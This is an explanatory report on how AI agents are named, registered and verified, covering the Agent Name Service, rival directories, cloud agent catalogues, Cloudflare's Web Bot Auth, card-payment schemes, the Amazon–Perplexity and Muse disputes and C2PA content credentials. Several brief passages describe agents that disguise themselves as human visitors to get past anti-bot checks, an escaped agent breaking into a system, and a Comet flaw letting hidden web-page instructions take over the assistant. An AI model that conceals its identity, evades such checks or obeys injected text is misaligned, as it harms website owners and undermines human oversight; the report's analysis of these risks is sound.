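Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) set out the procedure in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, a draft from April. Suppose a wholesaler that holds the domain name chairs.example wants to register an agent that takes orders from furniture shops:

1. The wholesaler's software creates a key pair for the agent. It sends the registration authority, which is the registry operator in ANS, a domain name (orders.chairs.example), a version number (1.0.0) and at least one address where other agents can reach this one.
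2. The authority sets a challenge of the kind Let's Encrypt uses, such as publishing a given text under the domain name.
3. The agent receives two certificates. A public certificate authority signs an ordinary web certificate for the domain name. A private one signs an "identity certificate" for the full name, ans://v1.0.0.orders.chairs.example, because industry rules bar public authorities from signing names of this form.
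4. The registration authority signs a record of the registration and adds it to the transparency log.
5. The wholesaler publishes short records under its domain name, which tell other agents how to connect and where to find the log entry.

Any change to the agent's code or configuration requires a new version number and a new registration. This rule addresses the problem of stale entries seen in China's filing system, but it depends on the wholesaler's honesty. The log is proof of which version the wholesaler declared and when, but a company that swaps the model behind its agent without registering the change keeps a valid certificate. Courtney and colleagues leave to future work the problem of proving which software is running.

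### What another agent checks

A shop's agent ordering ten chairs from a wholesaler can check the wholesaler's agent at three levels, and the shop chooses which. For "bronze", the shop's agent verifies the web certificate, as a browser would. For "silver", it also compares the certificate with a fingerprint that the wholesaler has published in the domain name system, using an extension that exposes forged records. For "gold", it also confirms that the log contains the registration. The wholesaler's agent can also require the shop's agent to present its identity certificate and prove that it holds the matching private key.

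The specification has changed since April. According to Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026), an AI-written news summary, an agent now checks that the log contains the other agent's certificate, that nobody has revoked the registration, and that the other agent holds the private key. An agent that checks offline, from a saved receipt, may not learn of a revocation for up to 2 hours and 10 minutes, long enough for a faulty agent to place many orders.

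None of these checks determines what an agent is allowed to do. The Agent Name Service's home page, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, notes that applications still decide that.

An ANS name also identifies a version of an agent, not a running copy, so a thousand copies of version 1.0.0 would share one entry. Registering each copy separately would overwhelm the system as designed. The draft calls for a registration authority to handle 1,000 registrations an hour, but a single agent that started twenty sub-agents a second would need 72,000 an hour.

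### Who wrote the standard and who runs it

ANS began as a research paper, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), by Vineeth Sai Narajala and three co-authors. In their design, the registration authority also validated the legal entity behind each agent. The 2026 draft makes that check optional, which makes registration easier but leaves many entries with only a domain name to identify who is responsible. The draft has five authors: two from the security non-profit OWASP and one each from Cisco, the consultancy DistributedApps.ai and GoDaddy, the largest seller of domain names.

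A technical steering committee, whose members the project lists on its website, now guides changes to the standard. The Linux Foundation describes the seven-part specification as "formalized", but the project still calls the documents drafts on its home page. Eleven organisations support ANS. CircleID names Cisco, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Infoblox and Salesforce among them.

Several of these backers sell domain services or certificates and would gain if agents needed them. In *ANS*, slides for a meeting of domain companies, GoDaddy's Bladel (2026) compared an estimate of more than a billion agents by 2030 with the roughly 350 million existing domain names. That is an obvious sales opportunity, but domain names also make technical sense because most businesses already have one and outsiders can test who controls it.

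GoDaddy runs a live registry and fills most of the important roles in it. According to GoDaddy's *Discover Verified AI Agents*, the company's certificate authority signs web certificates for agents that do not bring their own, and the public log is at a GoDaddy address. If GoDaddy also sold the domain name, it confirms that the customer controls the domain by checking their account instead of setting a challenge.

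Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that, under this arrangement, a company that runs both the registration authority and the log could forge entries with no independent check. Their main remedy is to publish the log's fingerprint regularly on a shared ledger that the company does not control. This would expose an operator that rewrote old entries or backdated new ones. As with the logs for web certificates, the owner of the domain name would still have to spot a new false entry.

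There is little evidence of how widely ANS is used. The Linux Foundation reports that another of its projects, the AGNTCY directory, can verify ANS identities, and that a search tool called ANS Finder has passed the conformance tests of a separate discovery standard. These integrations between software projects show little about how many businesses rely on ANS. GoDaddy's description of its registry doesn't give the number of registered agents. An outsider could track the log's growth because each signed checkpoint includes the log's size, but the total would overstate the number of agents, since every new version and renewal adds an entry. CircleID reports that a Cloud Security Alliance review in June found that the project's sample software used mock cryptography for demonstration. The project now offers a registration authority and log that developers can run on their own machines.

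### Directories with a different operator, or none

*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five ways of listing agents: Microsoft's company directory and four open designs. Three of its authors worked at Cisco, which started AGNTCY, and three at MIT, where the NANDA project began, so its descriptions are more useful than its judgements. The table adds ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain that the paper mentions only in passing.

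| Directory | Where the entries are | Who still has influence |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | One central database, which other directories copy | The registry's maintainers |
| A2A agent cards | Each deployer's own website | Whoever compiles the cards into a searchable list |
| AGNTCY | Many servers holding identical copies | Those who define the skill categories and admit servers |
| NANDA | A short index that points to signed files elsewhere | The index operators and the issuers of credentials |
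| ERC-8004 | The Ethereum blockchain | The makers of the sites and apps that read it |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced, connects AI systems to tools such as calendars and databases. Its official registry mostly lists these tools rather than the agents that use them. Publishers log in with an account from the code-sharing site GitHub. To use a company's name, they must also prove that they control its domain. The registry stores descriptions of the tools, while the code is kept on other sites. Apps copy the list instead of checking it live, so they would keep working if the registry briefly failed.

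Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation gave each of its eight top-tier (platinum) members one seat on the technical committee that reviews new projects. The committee does not vet individual registry entries, but these seats show that a neutral host can still reserve votes for its largest funders.

The A2A protocol has no operator that anyone could capture, because each deployer puts an agent card at a standard address on its own website. A shop that already knows a wholesaler's domain name can fetch the card directly, but a shop looking for a new supplier needs someone to collect the cards and rank them. The protocol itself is still governed by a steering committee. Under *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance*, companies at first appoint employees as the committee's voting members. The committee then chooses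 a lasting arrangement, which starts 18 months after the project's founding unless the committee picks another date. A2A joined the Linux Foundation in June 2025, so the default date is around the end of 2026.

AGNTCY spreads its records across many servers. Cisco released the software in March 2025, and Dell, Google Cloud, Oracle and Red Hat joined it as formative members under the Linux Foundation, according to APMdigest's *Linux Foundation Welcomes the AGNTCY Project*. The address of each record is a hash of its contents, so a shop can fetch the record from any server and detect tampering. The shop finds agents by searching a shared set of skill categories. Singh and colleagues concede that the signature service behind the records relies on a partly centralised root of trust. Server operators can also restrict the network to an approved list of peers.

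NANDA keeps its central index small. Each entry points to a file of "AgentFacts", which contains signed claims by the deployer or an outside body about what the agent can do. People can also read the file by a second route that doesn't reveal their interest to the agent's host, a privacy protection that most directories lack. The reader's software still has to determine which signatures to accept. For example, an auditor's claim that an agent handles medical data safely is useful to a hospital only if the hospital's software accepts that auditor.

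ERC-8004, a standard that went live on Ethereum's main network in January 2026, goes furthest in removing the operator. Registering an agent creates a token on the blockchain, and whoever owns the token controls the entry, which points to a file describing the agent. Separate registries hold customers' feedback and the results of outside checks. The design prevents anyone from rejecting an applicant for political or commercial reasons, but it also prevents anyone from deleting a scammer's entry.

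### Look-alikes and mass registration

A fraudster can pass every ANS check by registering a domain name such as chairs-billing.example. The fraudster controls that name, so both certificates and the log entry are genuine. Courtney and colleagues describe this threat using the example of a payment agent about to send $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. GoDaddy's promise that there will be "no more uncertainty" about who operates an agent is therefore too strong.

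The draft addresses this by attaching an outside identifier for the organisation, such as the LEI company code. A shop could then check that the code in the entry belongs to its real supplier, provided someone had verified the link between the code and the entry. But the identifier is optional, and Le Fil IA reports that the project has postponed its LEI component. For now, the safest course is to take the supplier's domain name from a signed contract or an earlier invoice and refuse payment requests from any other domain.

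Mass registration is cheap in all of these systems. Anyone who holds a domain name can create unlimited subdomains for free, GitHub accounts are free, and each ERC-8004 registration costs only a transaction fee. Someone could register thousands of near-identical shopping agents to crowd competitors out of search results, or have the agents recommend one another.

Operators have some defences. The MCP Registry's maintainers remove malware and spam, including mass-created entries, but they tell other directories to assume little or no moderation. ANS records who controls each domain, so a search tool could limit how many results one holder gets, although a spammer could get around the limit by buying many cheap domains. ANS also provides for independent monitors that compare an agent's live records with the log. The registration authority may hide an agent from searches only after several monitors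 report a mismatch and the authority confirms their evidence. This procedure would catch a hijacked agent but not an agent registered by a scammer, because its records would match the log.

ERC-8004 relies on users to filter out false praise. Anyone can create new accounts and leave feedback from them, so software that requests a summary of an agent's reviews has to specify which reviewers to count. A shop with no time to compile a list of reviewers would have to use someone else's. Whoever published the most popular list could then decide which agents look trustworthy, without having any power over the registry.

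### Standards bodies and the US government

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can post a draft there, and drafts expire after six months unless updated. The April draft of ANS was an independent submission without a working group's backing, and was due to expire on 15 October 2026.

The main competitor to the Agent Name Service (ANS) is DNSid, from the domain company Identity Digital. Vint Cerf joined DNSid's advisory council in July. Constantin reports that Cerf had left Google the week before, after 20 years. In September Identity Digital turned the project into a separate company called Known. DNSid asks an agent's owner to publish a single signed record in the domain name system, while ANS also covers version numbers and search. A third proposal, DNS-AID, helps software find agents but leaves others to determine whether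 those agents can be trusted.

If the researcher had published a record under either standard and the escaped agent had presented it, WorkOS could have found the owner at once. But an agent that breaks into a system does not need to present one, so the standards are more likely to help services that can refuse unidentified agents.

At the IETF's 127th meeting, held in San Francisco in November, participants were still working out what an identifier should refer to. Flanagan, who attended, describes a joint session of two groups, one on delegated logins and one on identifying programs across systems. They discussed whether existing login identifiers refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it, a distinction that earlier standards often did not make clear. Another session explored how to trace authority through a chain of agents. Flanagan argues that what an identifier should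 refer to depends on its purpose, and that some purposes may not require identifying the agent at all. She also points out that an agent that compares prices and never sees an advertisement threatens some companies' income, which gives websites a commercial reason to recognise agents.

In early 2026, NIST's AI centre asked for comments on securing agents. Courtney and colleagues cite this as a sign that verifiable agent identity will become mandatory in the United States, but that reads too much into the request, which doesn't require anyone to register an agent. NIST's identity project is also still limited to agents inside an enterprise.

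The call for "birth certificates" for agents is similarly narrow. PYMNTS used the phrase in August 2026 to summarise remarks by Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community. Cossa's own words were "a common identity system". He said that security practice had been to give each user and device as little access as possible, whereas agencies now give an agent everything it needs to work independently. His office planned to begin testing identity tools in the autumn. Such a system would cover the government's own agents, which intelligence agencies would be unlikely to want to list in a public log.

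### The contest for .agent

Thirteen applicants want to run .agent as a new domain ending. They include OpenAI, Meta, Google's subsidiary Charleston Road Registry, and the domain companies XYZ.COM and Radix, according to CircleID's *OpenAI, Meta and Registry Operators Seek New gTLDs*. ICANN published the list on 7 October 2026 and has not yet approved any of the applicants. The period for formal objections runs from 17 November 2026 to 16 March 2027 (Guillon 2026, *New gTLDs*).

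The Agent Community, a group with nearly 30,000 members, has applied for .agent on different terms. *We Filed the .agent Application. Here Is What It Took* (Nemethi, 2026) explains that the group can ask an independent panel to judge whether it represents a genuine community and, if it meets the criteria, can receive priority over the other bidders instead of having to outbid them. The group proposes that every .agent name should have an identifiable person or organisation that accepts responsibility for the agents using it. It also argues that the people who build and use agents should propose the policies, rather than a board that serves one company's shareholders. The group is arguing for its own bid, but its proposed registration rules would become part of its contract with ICANN.

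ANS and DNSid work with any domain name, so whoever runs .agent would not control agent identity as a whole. But customers may come to see a .agent name as the mark of a genuine agent, and businesses would then find it hard to do without one. If OpenAI ran .agent, its competitors would buy their agents' names on terms OpenAI set. ICANN's rules for this round prevent an operator from keeping a generic word for itself, but the dispute over .org showed how little protection customers have against price rises once they depend on a name.

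### Where control remains

Supporters of ANS make strong claims about its openness. In statements the Linux Foundation (2026) published in June, an Infoblox executive promised "no proprietary namespace and no gatekeeper". Scott Courtney of GoDaddy, the draft's first author, argued in another Linux Foundation announcement that the domain name system works "because no single operator owns it".

These claims are partly right. Anyone may run a registration authority, copy the software or check the log without an account. The wholesaler's agent takes its name from the wholesaler's own domain, so the wholesaler could move to another authority and keep the name and the reputation attached to it. Customers with .org names cannot switch to another registry and keep those names.

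But a new authority needs other people's software to accept its certificates. Under the draft, the standard developer kit installs the first operator's root certificate. Later it would download approved root certificates from a "Federation Registry", which lists every compliant authority. Whoever keeps that list could shut out a competitor without changing the open code. Courtney and colleagues leave the rules on fees, disputes, the allocation of names and the control of root certificates to a future paper, although ICANN and AFRINIC ran into trouble over these matters.

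Spreading the records over many servers does not remove this kind of power. In AGNTCY, an agent whose skill fits none of the shared categories is hard to find, so the people who write the categories influence which businesses get customers. An ERC-8004 entry stays on the blockchain permanently, but if most shops search through the same two or three websites, they won't find an agent those sites leave out. If the contract behind such a registry can be upgraded, whoever holds the upgrade key is also an operator in practice.

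ANS also gives the domain industry power over agents. A business rents its domain name, and if it misses a payment or a registrar suspends the name, its agent becomes unreachable. If checks of domain control keep failing, the registration authority treats the failures as a security problem and revokes the agent's registration.

Open code and portable names make it easier to leave a bad operator, which limits how badly an operator can behave. They would protect users better if different organisations ran the registration authority and the log, and if an authority excluded by the Federation Registry could appeal to someone outside the registry. The first real test will come when a competitor of GoDaddy asks to have its root certificate included in the standard software.

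## Registries run by cloud, network and payment companies

A large technology company can build a registry into products its customers already use, whereas an open directory such as the Agent Name Service has to persuade other companies to consult it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer catalogues that businesses can use to keep track of the agents they run. Cloudflare, which carries the traffic of more than 20% of web domains, keeps a list of bots and agents that influences which ones its customers' websites let in. Visa and Mastercard have started schemes for agents that pay by card.

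### Catalogues of a company's own agents

Suppose the furniture wholesaler's departments have built 200 agents to handle orders, invoices and complaints, and nobody has a full list. *AWS Agent Registry GA Marks the Shift From Agent Runtime* (Hayes, 2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 92% of security and IT chiefs at large companies could not see the identities of all the agents on their networks.

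Amazon's cloud division, AWS, previewed its Agent Registry in April 2026 and made it generally available on 31 August. The wholesaler would create a registry in its own AWS account. According to AWS, an agent then gets its entry as follows:

1. An administrator decides who may search the registry and whether new entries need approval.
2. The team that built the ordering agent submits a record describing it.
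3. A curator at the wholesaler approves or rejects the record.
4. Employees, and other agents, can now find the ordering agent by searching.

Amazon supplies the software, but the wholesaler runs the registry. The record contains an A2A agent card, and AWS's *Concepts and terminology* explains that the registry checks the card against the protocol's format. This check can catch a missing field but not a false description. A curator can later withdraw the record, which hides the agent from searches.

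InfoQ (2026) reported that, during the preview, any update to a record returned it to draft and required a new approval. That rule helps prevent stale entries but is a nuisance for teams that update their agents every week. AWS lets administrators turn on automatic approval, which it suggests for development environments, but a busy company might be tempted to use it everywhere.

Microsoft's Agent 365, which became generally available in May 2026, gives administrators direct control over agents. According to Microsoft, each registry entry shows an agent's capabilities, data sources and permissions, and administrators can block the agent, delete it or give it a new owner. Agent 365 also flags agents whose creators have left the company so that an administrator can reassign them.

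AWS and Microsoft also search for agents that nobody registered. According to Hayes, AWS looks for agents running on its AgentCore platform in any of the customer's linked accounts. Microsoft (2026) looks on Windows devices, starting with the open-source agent OpenClaw, and lets a company block the common ways of running it. Neither search would find an agent that an employee runs on a personal phone.

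Google Cloud's *Agent Registry overview* describes Google's registry as a catalogue of agents and tools "within Google Cloud". According to Google Cloud, other Google services can use an agent's identifier to control which data the agent may read.

### Whether entries carry over between clouds

Hayes doubts that these catalogues solve the problem of making different companies' agents work together, and warns that the market may stay siloed. The companies' documents only partly support this. AWS and Google both use the A2A and MCP protocols, so their entries have some common language. Microsoft has gone further with a preview feature that imports lists of agents from AWS and Google Cloud. It also publishes instructions for giving its Agent ID, the identity an agent uses to log in, to agents running on those rival clouds.

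The wholesaler's administrator can see from an imported list that an agent exists, but this falls short of mutual recognition between the registries. In AWS, the curator's approval determines who can find the agent. The administrator of the Microsoft system decides separately, under separate rules, whether to restrict the same agent's access to company files.

Entries may not even survive a reorganisation within one company. Microsoft used to show agents in two registries, which it is now merging into Agent 365. Entradiff's *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365*, a copy of a notice to customers, says that those who registered agents through the old programming interface will have to register them again. Microsoft's *Agent registry convergence*, however, says that "agent registration APIs remain supported". The two statements may refer to different interfaces, but a company with hundreds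 of entries would need to check whether it has to register them again.

Outsiders cannot search any of these catalogues unless the customer lets them. If one of the wholesaler's agents sent a furniture shop a wrong invoice, the shop would have to complain to the wholesaler, whose staff could then look up the agent and its owner. Capture is a fairly small danger because the customer pays for the list, controls the entries and wants them to be accurate. The bigger risk is that years of records and approvals make it hard to move to another cloud.

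### How a website checks a signed request

On the open web, the website and the agent's deployer may have no relationship at all. Cloudflare proposed a method for this case, Web Bot Auth, in May 2025. Websites had been recognising bots by their network addresses, which change as companies rearrange their equipment. Giving each bot a password for every site it visits would be impractical, as Cloudflare points out. With Web Bot Auth, a visit to the furniture shop goes like this:

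1. The agent's operator creates a key pair and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
2. The agent's software signs each request with the private key and adds a line saying where to find the public one.
3. The shop, or the network company that handles its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. It looks for the signer on a list and applies the shop owner's rule for signers of that kind, such as letting them in, slowing them down or turning them away.

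The signature identifies who sent the request, and the list helps a site decide whether to trust the sender. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) proposes a simple format for such lists, a text file of web addresses where the keys are stored. Anyone can publish one, and a shop can combine several. An operator can also publish a "signature agent card" with its name, a contact address, the agent's purpose and the expected number of requests per second. Like the details in A2A cards, these are the operator's own claims. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), two from Cloudflare and one from Amazon, have submitted the card to the IETF as a draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*.

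Amazon's AgentCore Browser, which rents browsers for agents to use, started with a single key for all its customers. Amazon plans to give each business customer its own key, so that a shop could block one misbehaving company without blocking the rest. The keys would still not identify individual users.

### Cloudflare's list and its critics

Cloudflare checks signatures for its customers and also keeps a list of "Verified" bots and agents. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* requires an operator to identify its bot honestly, by a signature or an older method such as a published list of addresses. The bot also has to behave well, which includes making requests at a reasonable rate and obeying robots.txt, the file that lists the pages a site's owner wants bots to avoid. The list separates bots that only their owner can operate from services that many people can direct. A shop might trust the company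 that runs such a service but not every user who gives it instructions. Cloudflare is experimenting with passing on information about the end user.

Cloudflare's Verified status has become less valuable to bots but harder to do without. Until July 2026, Cloudflare admitted every Verified bot by default. Lee and Becker, who work for Cloudflare, write in *Your site, your rules* that the status now only makes a bot eligible, and the website's rule for that type of bot decides whether it gets in. Unverified bots are still blocked by default. Lee and Becker call the loss of trusted status across Cloudflare's network "a deterrent with teeth". Since 15 September, Cloudflare's default for newly added domains has also blocked agents, Verified or not, from pages that carry advertisements. Lee and Becker reason that the owner of such a page wants a human to see it.

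For years, bot operators had little idea how Cloudflare decided on their applications. Laxman acknowledges in *BotBase for Operators* that they told the company applying felt like a "black box". Applicants had to email the support team to find out whether anyone had looked at their form. The number of new bots submitted each year has risen about sevenfold since 2023. In August 2026 Cloudflare automated most of the checks and began giving applicants a reason for each rejection. This is an improvement, but only the applicant sees the reason, so outsiders cannot compare how Cloudflare treats different companies. The published rules do not mention an appeal to anyone outside Cloudflare.

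Cloudflare has a commercial stake in which agents it approves. It sells websites protection from bots, and it also sells remote browsers for agents, competing with companies that need its approval. It has run a marketplace where AI companies pay to crawl websites, and in July it began a pilot that gives OpenAI information about activity on its network, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (2026). This doesn't prove that Cloudflare has favoured a partner, but a rejected competitor could reasonably want an independent review.

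Agent Community, a group bidding for the .agent domain ending, complains in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* that the arrangement "looks and feels like a moat". It argues that the best experience is inside Cloudflare's own network, and that new or specialised agents start at a disadvantage if the widely accepted mark of a good agent depends on one company's list. Agent Community is promoting its own identity scheme, so it is not a neutral critic. The open list format answers part of the complaint, because a website can import a competing list. Other companies also check signatures, including AWS and the hosting company Vercel, according to *web-bot-auth*, a blogger's guide to the protocol. But a small shop that never opens its security settings will get Cloudflare's defaults.

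Lee and Becker also concede that their system may not work for people who cannot "afford to be identifiable". They suggest that small sources of traffic will need more private methods, such as limiting requests without revealing who sent them. Chan and colleagues recommended a similar middle course for people who run an agent on their own computer.

### How many agents identify themselves

Staufer and colleagues still provide the best count of agents that use any of these methods. Of the 30 agents they examined, seven were verifiable by name and address and one signed its requests. They chose the 30 from 95 candidates, keeping products that could act with little supervision, were open to the public and had either many users or an important developer. The 30 were 12 chat assistants, five browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

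The researchers read documentation, websites and research papers, and sometimes tried a demonstration, but did not test how the agents behaved. Each developer had four weeks to correct its entry. About a quarter replied, and only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. The count therefore measures what companies disclose, and an agent could identify itself even if its maker had not documented this. The count also gives a rarely used product the same weight as ChatGPT. Some of the business platforms work mostly on a company's internal records, so they usually have no outside website to identify themselves to.

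Even so, the documents show that some developers deliberately make their agents blend in with human visitors. Browser Use, which makes one of the agents, advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". For 16 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or how the agent reaches websites. The count is as of the end of 2025, and the share of agents that sign their requests may have risen since, because Cloudflare and the payment networks now give operators more reason to sign.

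### Payment networks

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both build on Web Bot Auth, according to PPC Land. In each scheme, the payment company vets an agent before asking shops to trust it. The schemes appeal to shops because Visa and Mastercard already have relationships with the banks on both sides of a purchase and long-established rules for disputed charges, which an agent registry on its own does not have.

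In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) sees payments as the most promising early example. A scheme can combine a signed instruction from the customer, a tightly restricted means of payment and a record of what happened. If a customer authorised $400 for four chairs, a payment for forty would fail even if the agent had malfunctioned and the shop had not noticed. An order for four of the wrong chairs would go through, and the customer would have to dispute it in the usual way.

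Loosemore notes that agents are only beginning to make payments on their own, and he does not know whether the approach will work for benefits, health or housing, where no sum of money limits what an agent can do. The payment companies also have an interest in keeping purchases on cards. An agent that paid by bank transfer would need an identity just as much, but Visa would earn nothing from providing one.

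### Agents in the user's own browser

Signing is voluntary, so signatures identify only the agents that use them. Some agents work in the user's own browser, where the user is already logged in. Loosemore explains that a website may then receive the same cookies, account details and device signals as it would from the user. Unusual behaviour sometimes reveals that software is acting, but it cannot show whether the customer authorised the purchase.

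| How the agent reaches the shop | What the shop can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Signed request from a remote browser | Which company's key signed the request | Usually, which user sent the agent and what that user allowed |
| Known address range and program name | Whether the request came from the company's machines | The same |
| Payment scheme | Whether the network approved the agent and the payment is within its limits | Whether the purchase is what the customer wanted |
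| The user's own browser, undeclared | Whether the account login is valid | Whether a person or an agent is clicking |

Loosemore therefore advises organisations to limit the action as well as check the agent. A furniture shop could send a message to the customer's phone asking for confirmation before it accepts any order of more than twenty chairs. This would have caught the order for forty even if nobody knew that an agent had placed it. But real customers would have to confirm their large orders too.

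Perplexity's Comet browser is the best-known case of an agent that works this way. When a user asks its assistant to shop on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. The user's browser carries them out, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to stay out of customers' accounts, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Perplexity declined to use a program name that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

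Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under two anti-hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar Californian law. A district court ordered Perplexity to stop in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the order on 4 August. The federal law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the judges read "whoever" as a person and held that the user had accessed Amazon, with the assistant as a tool. They also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had asked the court to reject that reading, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

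The ruling does not give agents a right to access websites. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) stresses that the decision was preliminary, that the outcome might differ for an agent whose maker's servers contact the website directly, and that Amazon could still sue over its terms of service. In September the court left the ruling in place. Amazon then filed an amended complaint in which it relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the judges.

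### Amazon and Muse

Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new personal agent, on the evening of 20 September 2026, after Meta had refused to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon's reasons were that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Meta had said at the launch that Muse cannot see users' passwords. According to *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026), Amazon could not exclude Muse through robots.txt because the agent had no name to put in the file, so Amazon relied on its conditions of use. Amazon evidently found another way to recognise Muse, so undeclared agents can sometimes be detected.

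Amazon objects to more than the anonymity of shopping agents, so a registry alone may not resolve the dispute. It has complained that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the block as part of a wider contest over who controls the relationship with the customer. Amazon also plans to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests, so a valid signature evidently does not guarantee access.

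This complicates Chan's case for private operators, which assumes that websites will admit useful agents because they want sales. A small furniture shop probably would, but Amazon has its own shopping assistant and a large advertising business, and it can afford to lose some of the orders that a competitor's agent would bring. For that competitor, identifying its agent honestly mainly makes the agent easier to block. Perplexity's refusal to do so was bad for oversight but commercially understandable.

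Amazon's security concerns do have some basis. The appeals court found them unconvincing in the Perplexity case, but Staufer and colleagues describe several flaws that researchers found in Comet in 2025, including one that let instructions hidden on a web page take control of the assistant. A retailer has good reason to be careful about software with access to customers' accounts, but Amazon has a conflict of interest in judging the risk because it also competes with the applicant.

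### Speed and self-interest

Private operators have been much faster than governments. Shopify, Visa and Vercel had all implemented Web Bot Auth within six months of Cloudflare's proposal, whereas the EU's database of high-risk systems has not opened yet. Cloudflare can also test a signature automatically and withdraw a bot's status across a fifth of the web. No government registry outside China has comparable power over the systems it lists.

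The same speed lets a company change the terms for everyone else. In July 2026 Cloudflare announced that websites that block AI training would also block crawlers that combine training with search, including Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's. In August it set four disclosure requirements that such a crawler could meet to avoid the block. The rules may be sensible, and website owners can override them, but one company wrote them for millions of sites in less than two months.

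Amazon refuses other companies' agents in its shop but also rents browsers to agents through AWS, sells a registry for them and helps to write the format in which they identify themselves. Open standards limit the harm from combining these roles, because an agent's operator keeps its own key and can present it to any website. But they do not help when a dominant website or network rejects the agent. The operator would then need published grounds for refusal and a quick appeal to someone who does not compete with it. Neither Amazon's conditions of use nor Cloudflare's rules for Verified bots offers such an appeal.

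## Content Credentials and the list of trusted signers

Content Credentials are signed records of how someone made and changed a picture, video, sound file or document. A website checks a signed request only once, when it arrives, but a photograph may circulate for years, so the record has to travel with it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others formed in 2021, writes the standard for these records. It also keeps the list of trusted signers that tools use to check signatures, so it is a registry operator.

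### One photograph of a broken chair

Suppose a customer of the furniture shop photographs a broken chair, crops the picture and sends it in to support a refund claim. Under C2PA's specification, the credentials build up as follows:

1. The phone's camera software writes several statements, called assertions. They might include the camera model, the time, the location and a small preview of the picture.
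2. The software computes a hash of the image file and adds it as another assertion. Changing even one pixel would change the hash, so the statements fit only this file.
3. The software lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs the claim with a private key. The assertions, the claim and the signature form a manifest, which the software embeds in the file.
4. The customer crops the picture in an editing program. The program adds a second manifest, which records the crop, contains a new hash and refers to the original picture as an "ingredient". The program signs this manifest with its own key.
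5. The shop opens the picture in a checking tool, which recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and traces the signer's certificate to an organisation on the trust list.

The tool can approve a manifest at three levels. A "well-formed" manifest follows the format. A "valid" one also has a correct signature, and nobody has altered it since signing. A "trusted" one also comes from a signer whose certificate leads back to the list. Anyone can create a key and use it to produce a valid manifest, so the shop should rely only on a trusted one.

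A trusted result shows that a product with an approved certificate signed these statements, and that the parts of the file covered by the hash have not changed since. It does not show that the statements are true, as C2PA (2025) stresses. The customer may have broken the chair on purpose, or photographed a screen showing an AI-generated picture of a broken chair. The signature also belongs to the camera or editing program, not to the customer. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, the core standard does not attribute content to people or organisations, to protect their privacy.

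The shop would learn most if an image generator had made the picture and signed it, because the manifest would disclose the use of AI. The shop would learn very little from a missing manifest, since most genuine photographs have none either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as evidence when present and "silent when absent".

### How a product gets approved

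C2PA is a Linux Foundation project, like the Agent Name Service. In July 2026 its steering committee consisted of Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis Groupe, Sony and Truepic, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry. More than 400 other organisations belong to C2PA. Any member can join the group that writes the specification, and a company can apply for approval without becoming a member.

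C2PA's trust list contains only certificate authorities. C2PA keeps a separate list of approved cameras, apps and AI tools, and the authorities may issue signing certificates only to those products. C2PA therefore controls both who can issue trusted certificates and who can get them.

To get a product approved, its maker signs a legal agreement and describes how the product creates and stores its keys and prevents misuse. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* explains that C2PA's staff then resolve any questions with the applicant. A successful applicant receives a letter to take to a certificate authority. The authority verifies the company and the product before issuing a certificate, according to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate seller SSL.com. Products can qualify at two levels, and the higher one requires stronger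 protections, such as keeping the signing key in secure hardware.

The programme relies heavily on what applicants report. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) explains that C2PA let the first participants declare their own compliance because audits were complex and it wanted to launch quickly. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the system, found that C2PA certified products without examining their code or how they worked. The analysis covered an early version of the programme, and C2PA describes the programme as open to third-party testing, so the checks may become stricter.

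In one test, they used a Pixel 10 Pro, from the first phone series to reach the higher level. Google's camera software leaves the location out of the hashed data so that a photographer can remove it later. The researchers replaced the location with a false one, and an approved checking tool displayed it without a warning. The level indicates how well a product protects its keys and signing process, but a viewer could easily think it guarantees everything on the screen. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes that C2PA has not yet given guidance on how tools should display these levels.

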